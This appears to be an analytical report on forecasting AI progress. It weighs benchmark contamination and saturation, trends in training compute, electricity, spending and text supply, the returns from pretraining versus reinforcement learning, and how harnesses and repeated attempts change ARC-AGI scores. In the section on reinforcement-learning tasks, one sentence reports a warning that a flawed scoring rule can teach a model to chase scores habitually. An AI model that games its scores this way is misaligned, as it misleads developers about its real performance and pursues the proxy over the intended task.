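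Flawed tests may still rank models correctly if contamination adds about the same amount to every score. Reddy and Karmakar's results give this some support, since all six models kept their order when the wording became indirect. But Qwen's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 24.5 points to 9.4 with that wording. With the plain paraphrases, GPT-4o rose from fourth place to second, though it had written the new versions itself, which may have helped it. Reddy and Karmakar also report that rankings changed when other researchers rebuilt MMLU to remove contamination. Large differences between models are safer to trust than exact rankings.

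Hidden tests offer more direct protection, because a model can't memorise questions that its developers never had. However, Akhtar and colleagues found that hidden benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn against relying on secrecy. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were hidden, too few to support a general conclusion, and a model can also saturate a hidden test by becoming good at the task without having seen the questions. Using more questions, or questions selected by experts, seems to help more than secrecy, because benchmarks with these features tended to keep separating models for longer.

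*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests another option, which is to test AI on unsolved problems, and points to the open problems in FrontierMath and to a project called First Proof. Training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 is much stronger evidence of ability than any score on an old exam. The proof doesn't answer the objection about checkable tasks, though, because a computer could check every line of it.

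Researchers can also learn more from old tests by looking at how models solve the questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and had an AI judge compare newer models' correct solutions in pairs. It used these comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error was 5.3 times lower than with scores alone. Scores alone were an easy standard to beat, because the newer models all had perfect scores on the original questions, which left the previous generation's average as the best available guess. On science and mathematics, the method did no better than that guess in four of ten past periods. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

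Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 got 29% of the original questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. R1 was a leading reasoning model in early 2025, so a faulty set-up seems a likelier explanation than ignorance. Kapoor and colleagues, despite their doubts about benchmarks, give several more reasons for low scores. An agent that can do a web task may get stuck at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. Benchmarks also have small budgets for each task. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions, and doing that for hundreds of test questions would be too expensive.

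Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to supplement benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings, where people can step in when an agent gets stuck for an irrelevant reason and then study what it did. Such trials are hard to repeat and can also mislead. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that, by Google's own account, the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had written the system themselves or copied one of the many student versions online.

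## Whether computing power, data and their returns can keep growing

The case for present methods assumes that developers can keep adding resources and that doing so will keep producing better models. AI companies rarely announce the size of a training run in advance, but their data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones and expresses their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022.

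An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, which is a reasonable assumption, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The last column of the table applies this calculation to whole sites. The dates from July 2026 onwards are Epoch's forecasts.

| Site | Owner | Date | H100 equivalents | Operations in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
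| New Carlisle | Amazon | March 2026 | 690,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 6.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run that used all of Hyperion would be about 25 times larger.

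The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The planned sites imply slower growth, with a doubling about every ten months from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, though companies may have plans that Epoch hasn't found. Few of the forecasts go beyond January 2028. If the largest site grew 2.5-fold a year after that, it could do a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations at the start of 2030. If it doubled every seven months instead, it could do a run of 1.4 × 10²⁹. A company could do a larger run by linking several sites.

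These are upper limits, and companies may stay well below them. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next big pretraining run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, less than half of what Colossus 2 could do. On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed that run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The AI Futures Project's model suggests the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

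### Chips

The largest training run uses a small part of the world's AI chips. In January 2026, the world's total was equivalent to 15 million H100s (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*), and the largest single site had about 3% of that. Many of the other chips are used to answer users' questions or run experiments, and many belong to companies that don't train leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the total.

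The largest runs can therefore grow faster than chip production for a while. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's chips would double every year. Grok 4's run used about 1% of the computing that all the world's chips in January 2026 could do in 100 days, so the share would reach 100% in under seven years. Companies also need chips to serve paying customers, so fivefold growth has to end well before then.

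Chip sales may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July. Factories could make enough processors in 2025, but high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor, were in short supply, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Supply can still jump when a better chip arrives. Measured in H100 equivalents, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled to 2 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

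### Electricity and money

AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The New Carlisle site needs about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. At the same ratios, Hyperion would need almost 6 gigawatts and cost $185 billion. Newer chips do more work per watt and dollar, so both estimates for Hyperion are probably too high.

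The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, and AI to account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (November 2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment are holding back construction. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and companies won't build all of them.

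This forecast is hard to reconcile with the trend in chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year comes to about 40-fold in four years. Under the forecast, AI's electricity use could more than double in that time, since it starts as only part of the total, but it would rise far less than 40-fold. Either each operation will need a small fraction of the electricity it needs now, or the agency's forecast is too low, or chip growth will slow.

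Money may run short sooner. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch expected this spending to exceed the cash from the companies' operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find investors, so growth would depend partly on lenders' and investors' confidence in AI.

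Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, and Epoch AI says the company committed about $50 billion for 2026. Another two years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic to $640 billion a year, well over half of what the big cloud companies together expect to spend in 2027. Anthropic won't reach that level unless its revenue grows nearly as fast.

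### Text and its substitutes

In "Will we run out of data?" (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the useful stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for low-quality text and for training on the same text several times.

How soon a developer would need all of it depends on the size of the training run. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, and Hoffmann's scaling laws suggest about 20 tokens of text per weight, so a run of *C* operations should use about √(20*C*/6) tokens. That is about 40 trillion tokens for a run the size of Grok 4's, about 210 trillion for a run on Hyperion and nearly 600 trillion for one of 10²⁹ operations. On these assumptions, the text would run out between 2028 and 2030.

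It could happen earlier because many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token and do best with more text per active weight. Nesov assumes 60 tokens per active weight, and at that ratio a run on Hyperion would need about 360 trillion tokens.

Developers could keep training models even if they ran out of new text. They could build a larger model than the amount of text justifies and accept a smaller gain, or train on images and video, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. They could also have models write new training material. This works best where a program can check the result, because a proof that passes the checker is sound whether a person or a model wrote it. Elsewhere, models may learn from earlier models' mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when models train repeatedly on earlier models' unfiltered output,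 they lose the rarer parts of the original human text. Filtering the output and keeping the human text reduce that danger, but they don't add knowledge missing from both the text and the model.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, namely tasks that can be scored reliably. Anthropic has thousands of these. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that with intensive training, an oversight in even one scoring rule can teach a model to chase scores habitually. Writing good tasks takes skilled work, and their supply may become as much of a constraint as the supply of text.

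### What each kind of scaling buys

Pretraining lowers a model's prediction error, while reinforcement learning can raise its scores without changing that error. Kaplan's 4 December post combines OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table takes these figures from 机器之心's report.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
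|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretraining run, predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Scores also rose without better text prediction at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

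OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but METR found that the capability index did not speed up as much. Anthropic's loss, which it measures on different text, fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. That internal model scores 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. So pretraining is producing gains again, but nobody has found a stable relationship between lower loss and higher scores.

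### The cost of more reinforcement learning

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in "How Well Does RL Scale?" that gains from reinforcement learning had so far taken little computing power, but that this would not last. He began with OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a mathematics contest. Scores rose with the logarithm of both the computing power spent on reinforcement learning and the computing power spent on each answer, known as inference compute. But the line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so a tenfold increase in inference compute raised scores about as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

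Each new generation of GPT had needed about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times as much inference compute would have a similar effect. By Ord's conversion, the same improvement would require 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies had already scaled reinforcement learning by roughly a factor of a million, because they started from almost nothing. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $100, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning brings its cost to $100 million and only doubles the total. Ord thought that Grok 4 had roughly reached this point, with about equal computing power going to each stage. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about half a million. He calculated that it would take a million data centres the size of the one that trained Grok 4, and about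 five years of the world's electricity.

The calculation uses results from one early reasoning model on one contest, so the slope could be quite different for office work or for a model released in 2026. Ord also assumes that reinforcement learning doesn't become more efficient. If developers made it six times as efficient each year and used 2.5 times as much computing power for it each year, effective computing power would grow a millionfold in about five years. The increase would no longer be absurd, but five years is a long time for one generation's worth of improvement.

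A better reply is that developers can scale pretraining alongside reinforcement learning, which works better on a stronger pretrained model. Each attempt takes less compute on a smaller model, and Kaplan expects that companies would turn to intensive reinforcement learning on small models if they agreed to limit pretraining. His worry about this suggests he doesn't think the technique is nearly exhausted.

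Some later events fit Ord's argument. Amodei agrees with him that scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly again in early 2026, as one would expect if the easy gains elsewhere were running out, though there are other possible explanations. But Anthropic's score rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 174.6 for Fable 5.1 in August, while its pretraining loss barely moved, from 0.250 to 0.248, so something after pretraining was still producing large gains ten months after Ord's warning.

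### Larger runs or better methods

Kaplan says that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of the figure for Grok 4. backslashN notes that the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

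"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov suspects that the largest models, such as Fable, used more compute. Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even so, the statement weakens the case for forecasting AI progress from the size of the largest training run.

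It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that clever techniques matter very little. Both can be right if progress comes from thousands of small improvements that researchers find by running experiments, because experiments need chips too. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts numbers on this with a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

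L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. With the same labour and four times the computing power, progress goes 1.9 times as fast. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power, and that AI's share falls below half after allowing for this. The exponents are assumptions, but he says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

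The claim that scale drives progress is weak if "scale" means the size of single training runs, but much stronger if it means everything a company spends on computing.

Google DeepMind has credited its gains more to computing power than to help from AI. In October 2026 it said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in "Google DeepMind chief credits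 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in a few weeks. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published a breakdown that would let outsiders check which cause mattered more.

### Three years ahead

If the computing power behind leading models grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, it will be about 16 times larger in three years. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach the same benchmark performance about sixfold each year. Three years at that rate would reduce it 216-fold. Together, the two trends would be equivalent to using about 3,400 times as much computing power with today's methods.

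Other estimates of efficiency gains are much lower. Patel and Han's figures for pretraining come to about 1.9-fold a year if the gains from better data and better model design multiply. The last column below uses the 0.15 exponent from Hoffmann's scaling laws to show how far the reducible error would fall if all the gains went into pretraining.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Combined with 16 times the computing power | Fall in reducible error |
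|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 | 34% |
| 1.9-fold | 7 | 100 | 50% |
| 3-fold | 27 | 420 | 60% |
| 6-fold | 216 | 3,400 | 70% |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 16,000 | 77% |

The effective increase over three years could be 100-fold or 3,400-fold, depending on which published estimate of efficiency is right. The difference looks smaller in the last column because returns diminish. It could still matter a great deal, because small changes in error have sometimes come with large changes in what models can do.

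Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues use benchmark scores, which include gains from reinforcement learning, whereas Patel and Han ran small pretraining experiments. Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter only in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixtures of experts might make a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

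This means the two factors in the projection are not independent. If a shortage of chips, electricity or money stopped the largest training runs from growing, some of the efficiency gains would disappear too, and researchers would have less computing power for finding new ones. Davidson thinks the first effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to their current scale. Efficiency could also start to improve faster. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms is possible as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

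Whether better methods or computing power is the main driver of the combined growth depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year, they supply about two thirds of that growth, measured in doublings, which matches Kaplan's account. If they improve 1.9-fold a year, computing power supplies most of it.

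## How much performance depends on the way a model is used

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed that one model can get very different scores in different harnesses. The model scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. (François Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.) Anyone who uses such scores to judge how close AI is to AGI has to decide which score describes the model.

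### What each method adds

The easiest way to improve a model's performance is to change the prompt. A few solved examples usually show a pretrained model what kind of text should come next. Models trained to follow instructions depend less on such examples.

Writing out its reasoning gives a model more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. A model that has to give the product of 17, 24 and 31 immediately must do the whole calculation before it writes its first token. If it first writes that 17 × 24 is 408, it can read that number back and only has to multiply it by 31.

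Tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter do work that a language model does badly. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test had no tools.

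Memory between steps matters in any long task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

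Several agents can try different ideas and check one another's work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, using an open model on four modest processors. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed.

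NVIDIA (2026) announced that adding memory, tools and a supervisor had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. The supervisor monitors the main agent and can step in when progress stalls. But these additions probably contributed less than 70 points, because the 100% comes from the 25 public games, while the 30% matches Opus 5's score on hidden games that ARC Prize made harder.

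A model can even be trained further during a test. The breakthrough in the 2024 ARC Prize competition was test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the examples in each puzzle before answering it. Entries that used it reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC-AGI tests, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2020 winner, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored about 20%.

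### Repeated attempts need a checker

If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But a user who picks one of the ten answers at random will still be right only 20% of the time.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of yielding an accepted right answer and a 4% chance (5% of 80%) of yielding an accepted wrong one. Five in six accepted answers are therefore right, and more attempts cannot raise the success rate above about 83%.

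| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Success with ten attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 100% |
| 5% | 78% | 83% |
| 20% | 55% | 56% |
| All (no checker) | 20% | 20% |

Repeated attempts therefore help most with proofs and well-tested code. For other tasks, people often take the most common answer. That works if the model's wrong answers differ from one another. But if it gives the same wrong answer on 30% of attempts and the right one on 20%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

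Allowing ten attempts also doesn't raise the score if the model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Even when repetition helps, the returns can diminish quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computing power.

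Some published scores depend on a way of checking answers that users won't have. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They then reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. The approach is ingenious, but it used the benchmark's scores to decide which attempts counted, and an accountant who asks a model for the same report twice has no such score for choosing between the two versions.

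### Gains expressed as training compute

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues expressed the gain from a technique as extra training compute, because a ten-point gain on one benchmark may be worth more than ten points on another. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches some score with the technique, and a model without it would need *C′* to match that score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

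For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the estimates are lower bounds like this one, because the researchers relied on published results.

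| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Agents that share out work and keep notes | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
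| A trained checker choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | Unchanged |

The last row shows why these factors shouldn't be read as gains in general ability. GPT-3 was so bad at following instructions that a little training in that skill improved it as much as a very large increase in pretraining would have, while many other scores didn't change.

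Later results also showed a limit of this unit. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that pretrained models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in training compute. Reasoning models had passed that level long before. If no affordable amount of pretraining can match the score a technique achieves, *C′* has no sensible value, and the technique does more than save money on training.

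Davidson and colleagues did not determine how the gains change as models grow. They noted that many techniques work only once a model is large enough, which suggests that elicitation could become more valuable with scale. The ARC-AGI scores are one way to examine this in recent models.

### What the ARC-AGI tests ask

Chollet sees intelligence as efficient learning, so he designed the tests with problems meant to be new to whoever takes them. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, test-takers see a few pairs of coloured grids and have to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in a puzzle, and people take about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, a lower standard than one person solving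 them all.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. To score a level, the number of moves a human needs is divided by the number the model needs, and the result is squared, with a cap. If a person needs 10 moves and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If the model needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

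A score of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games won. An ordinary person would also score below 100%, because the baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The table gives scores on hidden tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the "standard" setup keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the "adapted" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories. Most of the figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, but the standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

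| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

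Scores rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to "ARC-AGI-2" by Chollet and colleagues. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model at launch scored 0.5%. Small offline systems also improved. The winning score in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

Training on similar puzzles probably explains part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. A model can generate millions of these puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones, so scores on it are better evidence of learning, though the games still have fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize plans a fourth test, about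 inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### Whose score is 99.9%?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a slightly inaccurate measure of the harness's effect, because the two scores come from different settings for how much Astra reasons. ARC Prize published the full comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
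| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning matters a great deal with the standard harness, presumably because Astra has to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move, but it hardly matters with the adapted one. The odd result in the last row may occur because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

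Critics say the adapted score measures a product rather than a model. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, calls both scores real but considers 62.7% closer to the ability of the model alone. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports the jump from 7.8% to 62.7%. The 7.8% and 99.9% scores come from different models and different harnesses.

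The adapted harness, however, contains no information about the games. It keeps Astra's own thoughts between moves, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are open to every customer but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. The comparison with people also favours the adapted score, because human testers had no notepad but could remember their earlier thinking.

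With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol still reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. The same two features raised Astra's score on the hidden games to almost 100%, so most of the difference between the two scores must come from the model rather than these features.

The adapted score is the better estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in a game like this, and the standard score shows how well it plays when it has to write down everything it will need. The choice of harness can also change which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and loses by 2 with the adapted one.

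### Astra without written reasoning

Even at the setting "none", Astra could write notes between moves. In September 2026, researchers tested it on 37 benchmarks without any written reasoning. Of these, 31 required a single-token answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, short answers | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, short answers | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
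| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

The ARC questions did not require a whole grid as the answer, so these percentages aren't comparable with the official ones. Still, Astra immediately does a lot of work that GPT-5.5 could do only by writing out the steps, if at all.

The researchers also estimated Astra's time horizon without reasoning. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Their best guess for Astra was 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. With reasoning and tools, even METR's lowest estimate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, although that was on software tasks.

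The guess for Astra's horizon depends heavily on an assumption about harder tasks. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The raw estimate was 2.5 hours, but it fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. One critic saw no good reason to assume zero on tasks of two to four hours, and thought the data showed only that the horizon was probably above 8 minutes. Astra's results are also too uneven for one number to summarise. Its horizon on KenKen, for example, was about half a minute.

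In another experiment, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points. This suggests that some of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the extra computation rather than from what the model writes. Adding the numbers had little or no effect on most of the other tests.

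### Revealing an ability or adding one

A harness can supply ability from outside the model. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which would work without a model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that explores each game systematically and maps the states it has reached. Although it learns nothing, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of the test, far more than agents built on leading language models. If someone put a language model inside such a program, much of the score would be due to the search.

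ARC Prize also hired researchers who had seen only three public games to build general harnesses, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that a handcrafted strategy helps where it happens to fit but does not carry over to new problems.

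The first of those results also supports the opposite view. Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid and carry out a winning plan once the harness supplied the strategy, so its original score of zero did not come from an inability to do either. In cases like this, the question of whether the ability was "already there" has no single answer, because some parts of it were present and one, the strategy, was missing.

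It is more useful to ask what would happen if one part changed and the others stayed the same. If a much weaker model does almost as well in the same harness, most of the performance comes from the harness. If the same harness helps on tasks its designers never considered, it is probably removing an obstacle to the model's performance. A stored set of human moves fails both tests. Retained reasoning passes both fairly well, since Sol gained much less from it than Astra did and OpenAI developed it for other purposes.

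Whether the gains shrink as models improve depends on the measure. Retained reasoning and compaction multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, Astra's by 1.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 1.4. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the multiple had to fall as models improved. As a share of the points each model had been missing, the gain grew from 29% for Sol to 96% for Astra at maximum effort.

Some techniques become obsolete. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas will move from outside harnesses into the models, as step-by-step prompting did when OpenAI built o1. Tufa Labs, which later won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its agent. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs credited its gains to better underlying models and to letting the model see images as well as text. But stronger models can also use help that weaker ones can't. For example, a place to run code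 helps a model much more if the model can write its own library of game solvers. The evidence so far suggests that the useful methods are changing, not that elicitation in general can add less.

This makes a failed test hard to interpret. By late July 2026, OpenAI had used two settings to triple Sol's score on the public games. Three weeks earlier, a reader could reasonably have concluded from Sol's 7.8% in the official table that it was very bad at learning unfamiliar games. A success without cheating shows that a system can do a task, but a failure shows only that one set-up did not work. The evidence that a model can't do a task is stronger when skilled people have tried good prompts, tools, memory, many attempts and some fine-tuning without success.

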